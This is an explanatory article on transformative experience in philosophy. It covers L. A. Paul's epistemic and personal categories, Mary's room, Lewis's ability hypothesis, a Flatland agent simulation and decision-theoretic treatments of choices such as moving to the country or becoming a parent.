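# Epistemic and Personal Transformative Experience: When a Changed Choice Reflects Learning and When It Reflects Changed Values

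## Two ways an experience can change what a person chooses

In philosophy, a transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term this meaning in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Her best-known examples are having a first child and becoming a vampire. She combined two older ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, David Lewis had already written about what experience teaches, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit had argued in 2006 that big decisions cannot be assessed rationally because they tend to change the person who makes them. People often choose differently after a transformative experience, and they may do so because they learned something, because they came to want something else, or for both reasons.

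### A move to the country

Joan lives in a city and prefers it to the country. Her employer sends her to a village for a year. At the end of the year she could go back, but she now prefers the country and stays.

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, gives two different ways of describing what happened to her. Both use credences and utilities. A credence is how confident a person is that something is true, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that the outcome will come about. On the standard account, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. People don't normally calculate this explicitly, but Villiger (2024) reports in *Transformative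 Experience* that Paul thinks ordinary people do something close to it.

On the learning reading of Joan's year, her utilities stay the same and only her credence changes. She assigns a utility of 5 to city life, 10 to country life that suits her, and 0 to country life that doesn't. Before the move, her credence that country life would suit her is only 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, which is less than the city's 5. A year in the village gives her good evidence that raises her credence to 0.9. The expected utility of country life is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so she stays.

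On the value-change reading, her credences stay the same. Suppose she grew up in a village and already knows what life there is like, including the quiet, the early dark and the neighbours who know her business. That life has a utility of 2 for her before the move and 9 a year later, though she has learned nothing new.

| | Learning reading | Value-change reading |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Credence that the country suits her, 0.2 to 0.9 | Utility of country life, 2 to 9 |
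| Country's expected utility before | 2 | 2 |
| Country's expected utility after | 9 | 9 |
| City's utility throughout | 5 | 5 |
| Joan's choices | City, then country | City, then country |

Someone who observes only Joan's choice can't tell whether her credence or her utilities changed. Both can also change together. If her credence rose to 0.6 and the utility of a country life that suits her rose from 10 to 15, the country would again have an expected utility of 9.

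A fuller record of Joan's behaviour might help distinguish the two readings. If a cousin could have told her for certain before the move whether the country would suit her, then on the learning reading she should have wanted to hear the answer. She would have moved on a yes and stayed on a no, so her expected utility before hearing it would have been 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, one more than if she had stayed without asking. On the value-change reading, the answer would have been of no use to her. Curiosity before the move is therefore evidence of learning afterwards, but only weak evidence, since many people pass up information they would have been glad to have.

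Some economists build the learning reading into their models. *Preference Discovery* treats a person's underlying tastes as stable and supposes that the person has to discover them by trying things. A mistaken ranking can therefore last a lifetime. The tastes most likely to stay hidden are those for things people rarely come across or expect to dislike, which roughly describes villages for Joan. If her employer had left her alone, she might have gone on choosing the city for forty years, and that consistency would not have been evidence that the city was better for her. But this kind of model can't show that Joan had stable tastes, because it assumes them.

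A rough test for telling the readings apart is whether the earlier Joan, fully informed, would have chosen as the later Joan does. On the learning reading, she would choose the country if she were told that it suits her, because she would then compare 10 with 5. She would not do so on the value-change reading, because she was already fully informed and still put the country at 2.

A fully informed Joan would know that she will come to love the village. She might still say that she does not want to become a person who is content with so little going on. To separate the two kinds of change, the test must therefore concern what she would choose by the values she has before the move, with the forecast of her later values counted as one more fact about the world.

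A worse problem arises when Joan could get the information only by spending a year in the village, and that year would also change her values. Nobody could then inform the earlier Joan without changing her values too, so it is doubtful whether "the earlier Joan, fully informed" refers to anyone.

### Paul's two definitions

Paul's two terms roughly match the two readings. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person "something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience". A personally transformative one "can change your point of view, and by extension, your personal preferences", and perhaps also who you are. Both quotations are from Paul's 2014 book, as quoted in *Choosing to be changed*, a paper on how to decide about such experiences.

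Paul later defined both kinds more fully in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019). An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what that experience is like, which descriptions can't do, and so enables them to imagine other situations that involve it. A personally transformative experience changes a core preference, and with it something important about what the person cares about or how they define themselves. Paul adds that they are still, strictly speaking, the same person afterwards.

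Both definitions are narrower than the readings of Joan's year. A good deal of learning involves no epistemic transformation. Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024) point out in *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* that learning something new does not always take a new experience. Joan may have discovered that the village has a Sunday bus and a decent doctor. Anyone could have told her that in a letter, and a dozen such facts might raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.9. Similarly, not every change of taste is a personal transformation. Joan could come home liking damson jam without any change in who she is.

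Paul calls an experience that is transformative in both ways simply a transformative experience. In her account, the epistemic change usually leads to the personal one. Knowing what the experience is like lets a person discover more about it, and those discoveries change what the person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the personal change might instead arise alongside the epistemic one, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists their order among the questions still open to experiment. If Paul is right, learning and value change need not be rival explanations of why Joan stayed, because finding out what the country was like may have changed how she valued it.

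### Four groups of cases

Either change can occur without the other, so experiences fall into four groups. In most experiences, neither change occurs, as when someone who has eaten pineapple a hundred times eats it again, or when someone has coffee with a new acquaintance.

Paul's example of an experience that is only epistemically transformative is tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit with a powerful smell. In her 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, she imagines a traveller in Thailand who must choose between ripe pineapple and ripe durian for breakfast. The traveller knows pineapple but has never tasted durian. Descriptions such as "eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer" don't convey the taste, and expert opinion doesn't help, because people with trained palates disagree about whether the fruit is delicious or revolting. So the traveller can't choose by asking which taste they prefer.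 But little is at stake, so they can toss a coin, and either way they will remain the same sort of person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a first taste of Vegemite and a first sight of colour as "probably" belonging to this category too. For colour the caution seems right, because a person who had lived without it until adulthood might well come to care about different things on seeing it.

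Values can also change without a new kind of experience. Socialisation can change them slowly. Suppose Joan spends a year among neighbours who think badly of people who are always in a hurry, and she comes to share their view. She grew up in a village, so nothing she met there was new to her. Injury can change values faster. Chang's *Transformative Choices* (2015) describes a pill that scrambles someone's brain and so changes who they are, which can be explained without mentioning anything the person felt. A blow to the head that turned a cautious driver into a reckless one would be similar. A blow that knocks someone out may not count as an *experience* in Paul's strict sense, but that hardly matters for decision theory. Briggs argued in 2015 that preferences can change without any transformative experience, and on that view the change in preferences causes the problem. Marcus Arvan's entry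 in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020) sets out the argument.

Neither example fits securely in the personal-only group. An injury usually leaves a person living in a way they never have before. Someone who loses their sight, for example, learns what blindness is like and may also come to care about different things. People can also learn something new through gradual change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple who took only ordinary steps together, such as a coffee and then a dinner, and who find decades later that they could never have imagined what they now have. Socialisation that lasts long enough might also lead to a life the person could not have imagined.

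The vampire example involves both changes. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of the 2014 book, Paul imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire, through a painless bite. The change is permanent and brings new senses, great strength and a diet of blood from cows and chickens. All the person's friends have already done it. They say that their lives now have a purpose they lacked before and that they would never go back, but also that no human can understand why. Paul thinks it suspect to rely on their word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Their enthusiasm raises the same puzzle as Joan's decision to stay, but with higher stakes. They may have discovered something wonderful, or the bite may have changed what they enjoy, and they would be equally enthusiastic either way.

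A first child is Paul's real-life case. What it is like to be a parent is bound up, she writes in the précis, with forming a bond to one's own child, and words don't capture it. Nor does it turn out alike for everyone. Some parents get more or less what they expected, and some find that the trade of difficulty for joy does not suit them. For others the life comes as a surprise, but becoming a parent re-forms them so that they welcome it. The re-formed parents are the ones to keep in mind. They approve of their choice, and their approval may owe as much to the re-forming as to anything they found out. (Paul argues, in the 2014 book and again in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), that a choice about parenthood is not rational if it rests on projecting what having a child would be like.)

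The classification of parenthood is also the most disputed. Several philosophers deny that parenthood is epistemically transformative. Harman thinks that bringing up a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what it is like, and Krishnamurthy says something similar about babysitting or raising a cat. According to Villiger, a number of critics accept that nobody can imagine being a vampire beforehand but deny that the same is true of being a parent. Arvan records doubts about the vampire case as well. If the critics are right about parenthood, it changes only, or almost only, a person's values. The test of the fully informed earlier self then becomes usable again, because a childless person could know enough to serve as that self.

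In reply to Harman, Paul concedes that Harman may already have known what being a parent would be like, in which case becoming one was not transformative for her. Whether an event is epistemically transformative therefore depends on the person, so becoming a parent can be transformative in this way for an only child but not for the eldest of seven.

Ismael (2019), in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, objects to sorting experiences this way. She argues that most choices, such as whether to live in Tucson or New York, aren't like tasting Vegemite or becoming a vampire, where a person either has had the experience or has no idea what it is like. People can partly imagine the lives they are choosing between, with effort, and they get better at it through friends, travel and novels. That seems right about Joan. Paul counts emigrating to a new country among the experiences that *can*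 be transformative, but moving to a village a few hours away is a smaller change. If Joan grew up in a village, the year could hardly have been epistemically transformative. If she had never slept outside a city, it might have been, to some degree, and the way she now talks about hedgerows won't settle whether her values changed as well.

### Whose choice counts

Suppose Joan kept her flat in the city and left her brother in charge of it. Before she went, she told him to keep it whatever she might say after a year with the cows. Now she has written to ask him to give up the lease.

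If the year only taught Joan things, her brother's decision is easy. She gave her old instruction without knowing what she was turning down, and the letter is right by the values she held then. If the year changed her values and taught her nothing, the old instruction was not based on a mistake, and she may even have given it because she expected this change. Following the letter would then mean favoring her new values over her old ones, and he needs a reason for that besides the letter's later date. He may have one, since she is the person who has to live with the result. If the year did both, in a way that nobody could have separated in advance, he cannot ask what she would have told him had she been better informed, because she could only have become informed by going, which also changed her values. Joan faces the same problem when she remembers what she told him, because she too has to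 work out which of her two choices should determine what happens to the flat.

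## What only experience can teach

Joan's letter about the flat should carry more weight with her brother if she wrote it knowing something she hadn't known when she left. She learned some things in the village that he could have learned by telephone. The rest of what she learned is what it is like to live there, and philosophers disagree about what a person gains by learning that. Some think it is knowledge of a fact, which would make Joan better informed, in the ordinary sense, than she was when she left. Others think it is closer to a skill, like knowing how to whistle.

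### Mary and the colour red

Much of this argument relies on a thought experiment from Jackson's (1982) *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths reach the eye from a ripe tomato and what they do to the brain. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought she would obviously learn something. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there must be more to know than that, and that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, must be false.

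Most people agree with Jackson that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red, whether or not they accept his conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reports a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner in which 82% of respondents gave this answer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a well-known dissenter, thinks that someone with complete physical knowledge could work out what colours look like, and that nobody could fool her with a blue banana.

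Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, explained that the argument depends on what Mary learns about other people after her release. Their experiences of tomatoes and sunsets had always had a feature that was obvious to them but unknown to her. The argument does not depend on what she learns about her own experience of red, because she had none to know about before her release. It also does not depend on how good her imagination is, because people use imagination when they lack knowledge, and if physicalism were true she would already have the knowledge.

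Someone making a choice, like Joan, has a different interest in the case. She wants to know what the country will be like for *her*, not to refute physicalism. She also knows far less than Mary. Ongchoco and colleagues, including Paul, say they have in mind an "ordinary Mary" who knows about as much as a present-day scientist. Jackson later gave up the argument, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he came to think that in a world like ours, enough physical information would in principle let someone deduce the redness of red. But nobody choosing a breakfast or a village has nearly that much information, so Paul's claim could still be true of them.

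### Lewis's reply

David Lewis agreed that experience gives people something lessons can't, but denied that it is information. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983), gaining information means ruling out some way the world might have been. If tasting Vegemite did that for someone who already knew all the physical facts, two possible worlds could match in every physical respect and still differ, which Lewis, a materialist, could not accept. He proposed that the taster gains abilities instead. They can now recognise and imagine the taste, and by imagining it they can predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988), he listed the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

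Lewis's 1983 piece uses an analogy to make the idea easier to accept. It describes a machine with two parts. One part stores facts and reasons with them. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognize that pattern again. Giving the first part a complete description of a new pattern doesn't give the second part a template. When the machine is then shown the pattern, it makes a template and can recognize the pattern, which it couldn't do with the description alone. Lewis thought people might be rather like that.

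Jackson replied by extending Mary's story. Suppose that while she was in the room she heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. She gets out, sees a tomato, and thinks she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising wildly from one case. Jackson argued that since her abilities stay the same while she wavers, she must be wavering about whether she has learned a fact.

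The reply may be aimed at a stronger view than Lewis held. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, points out that Lewis never claimed Mary gains only abilities. Lewis allowed that she also learns things about her own situation, such as that she is seeing colours now, and found it plausible that she gains new concepts for thinking about facts she already knew. If so, Mary could be worrying about an old fact in a new way.

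A more direct objection to Lewis is that someone can have the abilities without knowing what the experience is like, or the reverse. The philosopher Earl Conee imagines Martha, who is superb at visualising a shade that lies between two others. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy and fire red, both of which she has seen, so she can now imagine it. Conee says that until she does, she still doesn't know what seeing it is like. Conversely, a person who can't imagine colours at all seems to know what green is like while staring at something green. If those judgements are right, the abilities and the knowledge aren't quite the same thing. Martha would still be as good as informed if she had a choice to make, though, because she could find out whenever she liked by imagining the colour.

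### Whether the later self is better informed

On Jackson's original account, a person who comes to know what something is like learns a fact that no description could have given them. If that is right, then when Joan told her brother to keep the flat, she lacked a fact about the alternative that nobody could have told her by letter.

On Lewis's account, the year gave Joan an ability. She can now picture a wet Tuesday in February with the bus cancelled and tell how she would react. Gaining this ability need not rule out any possibility, but using it will, and what she learns by using it is ordinary information. Whether she would enjoy a second winter is a plain fact about her, just like whether someone would take more of the ice cream. A cousin who knew her well might have told her this before she moved.

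So on Lewis's account, experience may be the only normal source of the ability, but a person can learn the facts it helps them discover in other ways. The earlier Joan could have known that she would like the village without being able to picture liking it. If she did know, it is less obvious that her later self is better informed, even though she has gained the ability to picture it. Her brother would then have a weaker reason to treat the old instruction as a mistake. On either account, he would need to ask what she knew when she left.

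Knowing what an experience is like also doesn't help a person choose until they know what it is an experience of. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin makes a related point with the example of Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white world for one with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no sky and no pictures of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Marianna learns what blue is like before she learns that the sky looks this way to other people. Similarly, Paul's traveller in Thailand might once have eaten durian in a pudding without knowing what it was. They would know the taste but not that it was durian's, so it wouldn't help them decide what to order.

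### New kinds and new mixtures

Paul counts only new *kinds* of experience as epistemically transformative. Every experience is new in some respect, so if any novelty were enough, eating another apple would be epistemically transformative.

Ongchoco and colleagues explain the restriction with an avocado and raspberry milkshake. Someone who knows the taste of avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can combine them in imagination and get a fair idea of the result, but a colour-blind person who is about to see red for the first time has nothing to combine. Hume's missing shade of blue and Martha's cherry red are like the milkshake, because people can work out one shade from its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example from Zimmerman and Ullman. Someone who comes across an unfamiliar yellow grape can expect it to taste roughly like green and red ones, and someone who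 has never eaten a grape can still go by other fruit.

Whether an experience is of a new kind therefore depends on what the person has already been through. Jackson's 1982 paper also describes Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. To him the two colours are as different as yellow and blue. If surgeons could give everyone eyes like Fred's, seeing the extra colour would be a new kind of experience for everyone but him. Likewise, a person who has never tasted avocado has to guess at part of the milkshake's taste.

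It is less clear how finely to divide experiences into kinds. Ongchoco and colleagues group them by how similar they are to live through, but similarity comes in degrees. A few childhood summers may have acquainted Joan with living somewhere quiet, but not with living through a winter in a village where everyone knows you. Paul and a critic could therefore agree on everything that had happened to Joan and still disagree about whether her year was epistemically transformative, because they define the kind of experience differently.

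One response, defended in *Knowing what it's like* (2023), is that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, from exact to approximate. On this view, Lewis had some knowledge of what Vegemite is like even though he never tasted it, since he presumably knew that it was nothing like a peach. Most philosophers would say that he had no such knowledge because he lacked the experience.

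### An agent that gains a dimension

Ongchoco and colleagues tried to make the difference between a new kind of experience and a new variant measurable. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that has to act without seeing everything. The world is always in one of a fixed list of states. The agent doesn't know which, so it assigns each state a probability and revises these by Bayes' rule whenever it observes something. Each action can change the state, produce a new observation, and bring a penalty or a reward. An algorithm then works out a policy, which specifies what to do given the beliefs the agent might reasonably come to hold. In this study, an agent's "knowledge" means its policy, which is closer to Lewis's abilities than to Jackson's facts.

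The setting comes from Edwin Abbott's *Flatland*, a story about life in two dimensions. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that contains one of four objects, a square or one of three rectangles, and has to identify it. From inside the plane it sees only an edge, so it has to look from several places. It loses 0.10 points for each step or turn. It gets one guess, gaining 2,000 points if right and losing 1,000 if wrong. The four objects are equally likely, so guessing immediately would score 0.25 × 2,000 − 0.75 × 1,000 = −250 on average. The agent would lose only 10 points by taking a hundred steps, so it does better to look carefully first.

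The researchers trained an agent in this flat world and then changed the world in one of two ways. In the first, the agent could jump above the grid and look down, which gave it four observations it had never had before. In the second, the grid grew to 12 by 12 but stayed flat. They measured how long the algorithm took to reach a good policy for the new world when it started from the old one.

Learning time alone would reveal little, because one world may be easier to learn than the other. So the researchers compared each agent with a twin whose prior knowledge they had scrambled. The twin had the same policy, but with the links between beliefs and actions shuffled at random, so it began with as much stored material but could use none of it. If an agent learns much faster than its scrambled twin, its old knowledge is helping. If the two take equally long, the agent is in effect learning from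 scratch, and the researchers propose this as the signature of an epistemically transformative experience, though not as a definition.

They first checked that computing time was a sensible measure of learning by scrambling part of the flat-world agent's policy and making the agent relearn the same world. Relearning took an average of 18.48 seconds with three-quarters of the policy intact, 26.60 with half, and 30.07 with a quarter. They then ran the main comparison 1,000 times for each combination.

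| New world | Prior knowledge intact | Prior knowledge scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |
| Larger, still flat | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |

Prior knowledge made the agent almost nine times as fast in the larger flat world, but it gave no detectable advantage in three dimensions (p = 0.43, so a gap of that size could easily be chance).

The researchers also measured how much each move changed the agent's policy. For each set of beliefs, they compared how likely the agent was to choose each action before and after the move, giving more weight to the places it visited most. The move to three dimensions changed the policy about six times as much as the move to the larger flat grid (0.024 against 0.004). In the larger flat grid, the agent mostly changed what it did in the middle, while in three dimensions it mostly changed what it did near the edges,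 where it did most of its looking.

The tie in three dimensions may also be due to the new task being very easy. The agent only has to jump up and look down, and even the scrambled twin learned this faster than the well-prepared agent learned the larger flat world. Years of reading maps may not help a driver learn to follow a satnav, but that doesn't make using one a new kind of experience in Paul's sense. A harder three-dimensional task, with objects that look much alike from above, would be a better test.

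The measure can also miss a new kind of experience. Suppose a colour-blind electrician who identifies every wire by its label has an operation and sees red for the first time. Almost all of the electrician's working knowledge still applies, and Ongchoco and colleagues accept that seeing red would hardly change an agent's policy in a world where red made no new strategy possible. But on Paul's definition, the electrician has learned what red is like, just as Mary did. The model measures how far a new experience makes old know-how obsolete, which often accompanies epistemic transformation but is a different thing.

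In a separate online study, the researchers asked fifty people to imagine being a circle in Flatland and to show on a slider which of the two new worlds would be harder to imagine, which would change their actions more, and which would be harder to describe to friends back home. On all three questions, their answers leaned reliably towards the three-dimensional world. The evidence was weakest for imagining (p = 0.034, against less than 0.001 for the others), even though that question is the closest to Paul's definition. The participants had also lived in three dimensions all their lives, so they had to guess what it would be like not to be able to imagine a third. The results show that people find the distinction natural, but not that a real Flatlander would be unable to imagine the third dimension.

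The agent's goal stays the same throughout the simulations. The researchers set the costs and rewards once and report no change to them between worlds, so a correct guess is worth 2,000 both on the plane and above it. The agent acts differently afterwards because it has found a lower-cost route to the same goal. This matches the reading of Joan's case in which her choice changes because she has learned something.

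Ongchoco and colleagues close by suggesting that the framework may help with changes in a person's "value functions". In models of this type, however, the value of an action is the reward the agent can expect to follow from it. This value can change a great deal while the rewards stay fixed, just as Joan's expected utility for country life rose from 2 to 9 when only her credence changed. To model a personal transformation, they would have to change the rewards. For example, the agent might go up once to identify a rectangle and from then on be willing to give up other rewards to be up there, even with nothing to identify.

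### How much a person can know beforehand

The two worlds in the simulation were near opposite extremes. Most of the experiences people worry about lie somewhere in between, and much of the criticism of Paul concerns these. Harman argues that people can learn a good deal about parenthood from similar experiences, such as having younger siblings, and Krishnamurthy makes the same argument about babysitting and having cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation by Sharadin, who starts from facts anyone can find out about parents, such as that they are short of sleep and money. Many people already know what those shortages are like, so they can build up some idea of parenthood, roughly as they would with the milkshake.

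That seems right but incomplete. Being tired and poor isn't the same as loving the child who made you so, and that bond is the part of parenthood that Paul thinks words don't capture. Harman's example of the sibling comes closer to providing experience of it.

Paul's reply, that Harman may have known already, follows from the point about personal history. But it makes the general claim about parenthood harder to test, because the claim then excludes anyone who turns out to have known beforehand. The remaining question is how many people deciding whether to have a child have a past like Harman's. Where families are large, most of them may have one.

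Other critics put more trust in imagination. Kind argues that a first evening of babysitting and a first child differ in degree, so someone with a good enough imagination could work up gradually from one to the other. According to the encyclopedia, Arpaly blames people's "crappy" imaginations for much of what looks like a special kind of ignorance. Often, some detail has never occurred to them. Few people have considered, for example, that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Overconfidence does more harm. A family may refuse to believe a depressed relative because they think they can already imagine depression.

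If Arpaly is right, people could learn some of what seems to require experience by asking good questions. Joan could have asked her cousin what people do there on a Sunday in November, and what happens when the boiler breaks. But even if she could in principle imagine the answers, she might not manage it before the lease runs out. These replies are also weakest in the cases most like Mary's. Someone blind from birth, for example, has no obvious starting point for imagining sight.

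The philosopher Yuri Cath defends a middle position. Memory is imperfect too, Cath argues, and people rebuild a past experience each time they recall it. If a patchy memory of last winter is good enough for knowing what winter is like, a model put together by imagination shouldn't fail just because it is patchy. Cath also thinks that other people's accounts can give someone partial knowledge of what an experience is like. On Paul's view, as Villiger explains, second-hand reports are not enough for a person to simulate an experience, with one exception: they may learn that it resembles something they have been through themselves. That exception could cover a lot of useful testimony. "It's like being the new child at school, for about a year" would tell Joan quite a lot. (Whether reports can also tell her how *good* the life would be for her is a separate matter.)

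Moss argues that even plentiful reports are less informative than they look. Suppose half of the people who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural, an injection that numbs the pain, describe it that way. If an expectant mother plans to decline one, the 50% figure doesn't give her own chance of finding birth miraculous, and if she can't rule out declining one, she doesn't know that it does. People often can't tell which differences between them affect how they will find a transformative experience. Joan might hear from forty people who had moved out of the city that the quiet stops being strange by Easter. She can check that against her own memories if she grew up in a village, but if she grew up over a bus station, she would need to know whether any of the forty had too, and whether it made a difference.

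## Choosing when you cannot know what the outcome will be like

Suppose Joan's employer wants to know by Friday whether she will move to a village, and she has never lived in one and doesn't know what a winter there is like. Suppose also that she will want the same things from life whether she goes or stays, which sets aside the further difficulty of choosing when what she wants is about to change. Paul thinks that even then, Joan can't decide rationally in the ordinary way, by asking which of the two lives she would rather be living.

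### Paul's argument

Applied to Joan, the argument runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally between the village and the city, Joan has to compare their expected utilities, so she needs a utility for each possible outcome.
2. In a choice about her own life, much of an outcome's utility is its subjective value, the value it has for her because of what living through it is like.
3. She finds an outcome's subjective value by imagining herself living it.
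4. Nobody can imagine a new kind of experience before having it.
5. So Joan can't give village life a utility or work out its expected utility, and she can't rationally choose either to go or to stay.

A more cautious rule won't help Joan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad still has to know how bad the outcomes are. Joan also can't just add up the parts she knows, which are the rent, the commute and how often she would see her mother. Paul argues that what the life feels like might be good or bad enough to outweigh all of them.

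Villiger (2024) identifies three assumptions behind Paul's argument, all of which philosophers have challenged. The first is that credences and utilities are real states of mind, which a rational person has to reason with. The second is that subjective value matters in decisions of this kind, and the third is that people have to assess it by imagining the outcome.

Philosophers have also asked how widely the argument applies. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) imagine that someone asks Mary, newly out of her black-and-white room, on a date. If the argument is right, and she gives any credence to the date one day leading to a child, she must assign a utility to being a parent before she can rationally say yes. Almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience, so almost no decision would be rational. In later work, Paul concentrated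 on high-stakes choices, where people's reports conflict and the person's core preferences may change. Dougherty and colleagues reply that conflicting evidence and changing preferences are familiar problems for decision theory, whether or not the experience is of a new kind.

### Whether a rational person has to know her utilities

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, separates two ways of understanding decision theory with an example like this. A man takes an umbrella when he leaves the house. Rain is likely, he hates getting wet and he doesn't mind carrying it, so taking it maximises his expected utility. But he takes it only because he tries to dress as much like Mary Poppins as he can. He is rational if the theory only evaluates choices, but not if it also governs the thinking behind them. Paul's argument is about the thinking. Joan may well pick the option that is in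 fact best for her, but on Paul's view she can't pick it *because* it is best.

Paul sometimes hints at a stronger claim, that until Joan has lived in the village, there is no fact about how much utility living there has for her. In that case, nobody could call her choice rational, even judging by its results. Pettigrew doubts that Paul's examples support the stronger claim. If utility measured pleasure, for instance, there could be a fact about how much she would enjoy the village even though she could not know it.

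Many economists think of utilities as numbers that summarise Joan's preferences, which show in what she chooses, rather than as something she could look up in her own mind. On their view, her choice is rational as long as her preferences are consistent, for example if they don't run in a circle. Villiger (2024) reports Isaacs's argument that standard decision theory requires people only to choose by their current preferences, which they can have without access to their utilities. A transformative choice is then just a choice with a lot of uncertainty. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, also read Paul's conclusion as conditional. They take her to claim that transformative choices can't be rational *if* one assumes what she sees as her culture's model of rational decision-making.

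This seems right about the theory, but it doesn't help Joan much, because she is still trying to form a preference. She could accept that either preference would be fine so long as it fits with her others, and still not know what to tell her employer. But the reply does narrow Paul's claim to one way of making up one's mind, which is working out how good each life would be. Someone who decides another way may still be rational.

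### Judging an experience by how others take it

Mary prefers sugar to salt, and her prison guard has the opposite preference. They may have the same sensations and value them differently, so knowing what an experience is like is separate from knowing how much it is worth to someone. Dougherty and colleagues use this to deny that imagining an experience is the only way to judge its value. Their main example is the Mystery Closet, a closet at a funfair where customers have an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Entry is free, and thousands have tried it and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but it would be rational for her to go in.

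The same goes for bad experiences. Most people don't know what torture is like, but they would still be right to refuse to undergo it for a couple of dollars. Evidence can come from behavior as well as from what people say. A dog that keeps running in and out of the sea after a ball is plainly enjoying itself, though nobody knows what it is like to be the dog. And someone who has been revolted by soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies can make a fair guess about whether they would like Vegemite.

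Paul has told Dougherty and colleagues that she agrees it can be rational to trust the reports in a case like the closet. That is a large concession, because it means a person can sometimes put a value on an experience they can't imagine. She still thinks new kinds of experience pose a special problem, because people often come out of them with very different opinions.

Mary can still do the calculation if the only problem is that people disagree about durian. If half of those who eat it quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she can give each possibility a credence of 0.5. She might then avoid the fruit if she is cautious and try it if she likes taking risks.

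Dougherty and colleagues suspect that Paul's examples draw on both ignorance of what will happen and ignorance of what an experience is like. Someone looking at a grey sky doesn't know whether they will walk home wet or dry, but they know what both are like. We don't know what it is like for a bat to find an insect by echo, even if there is only one experience it could be. Paul's would-be vampire worries about finding chicken blood disgusting. That is mostly uncertainty about what will happen, which decision theory was made to handle.

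### Treating one's own utility as an unknown

Pettigrew, who spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, develops this into a general method that treats uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about oneself alike. For example, a person deciding whether to apply to adopt doesn't know whether the application will succeed or how much they would value being a parent.

In what Pettigrew calls fine-graining, the person begins with a single outcome, becoming a parent, whose utility they don't know. They replace it with several more specific outcomes, such as becoming a parent and valuing it greatly, or becoming a parent and wishing they hadn't. They know the utility of each of these because the description includes it. They then need only a credence in each, which other parents' reports can help them form.

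In Pettigrew's example, being a parent has one of three utilities, and the person bases their credence in each on the share of existing parents who report it. Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that the application is certain to succeed.

| Utility of being a parent | Credence | Utility × credence |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.3 | −3.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Expected utility** | | **−0.8** |

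If life without a child has a utility of 0 for this person, they shouldn't apply. Seven in ten parents are glad to have a child, but the other three are so unhappy that the expected utility of having one is below zero. The person should apply if life without a child has a utility of −1 instead.

Testimony usually doesn't provide all the information the calculation requires. A parent who says that parenthood was hard but worth it hasn't given a numerical value such as 3. Someone still has to place that remark on the same scale as the applicant's own feelings about friends, sleep and work.

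Moss objects to the credences themselves. As Pettigrew explains, Moss worries that people often can't tell which group's figures apply to them, and she holds that a credence can be a reason for a choice only if it amounts to knowledge.

One of Pettigrew's cases concerns an applicant who is moderately anxious and thinks that anxious people may experience parenthood differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of anxious parents value parenthood at −12, 55% at 3 and 5% at 10. Its expected utility is then −2.65. If life without a child is worth −1, applying has a higher expected utility than not applying on the figures for all parents, but a lower one on the figures for anxious parents.

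On Moss's view, an applicant who doesn't know which figures to use isn't entitled to simply adopt one set. Their permissible choices depend on the right rule for choosing with imprecise credences, which philosophers dispute. A liberal rule permits any option that is best on at least one set of figures, so the applicant may either apply or not. A conservative rule permits only an option that is best on every set, so it permits neither choice, which is close to Paul's conclusion. But if life without a child were worth 0, both sets would favour not applying, and it wouldn't matter which one was right. The funfair closet is safe for a similar reason. When thousands of customers all agree, it is hard to think of a group Mary might belong to that would have hated it.

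Pettigrew agrees that copying the figures for all parents would be a mistake, and thinks it a worse one than Moss does. Someone who knows that Craig has an identical twin, and can't tell the two apart, can't know that the man in the supermarket is Craig and isn't even justified in believing it. But the applicant doesn't have to rule out the figures for anxious parents. They can assign a credence to each set of figures and use those credences to average them. With equal credences, the expected utility of being a parent is −1.725, so the applicant shouldn't apply.

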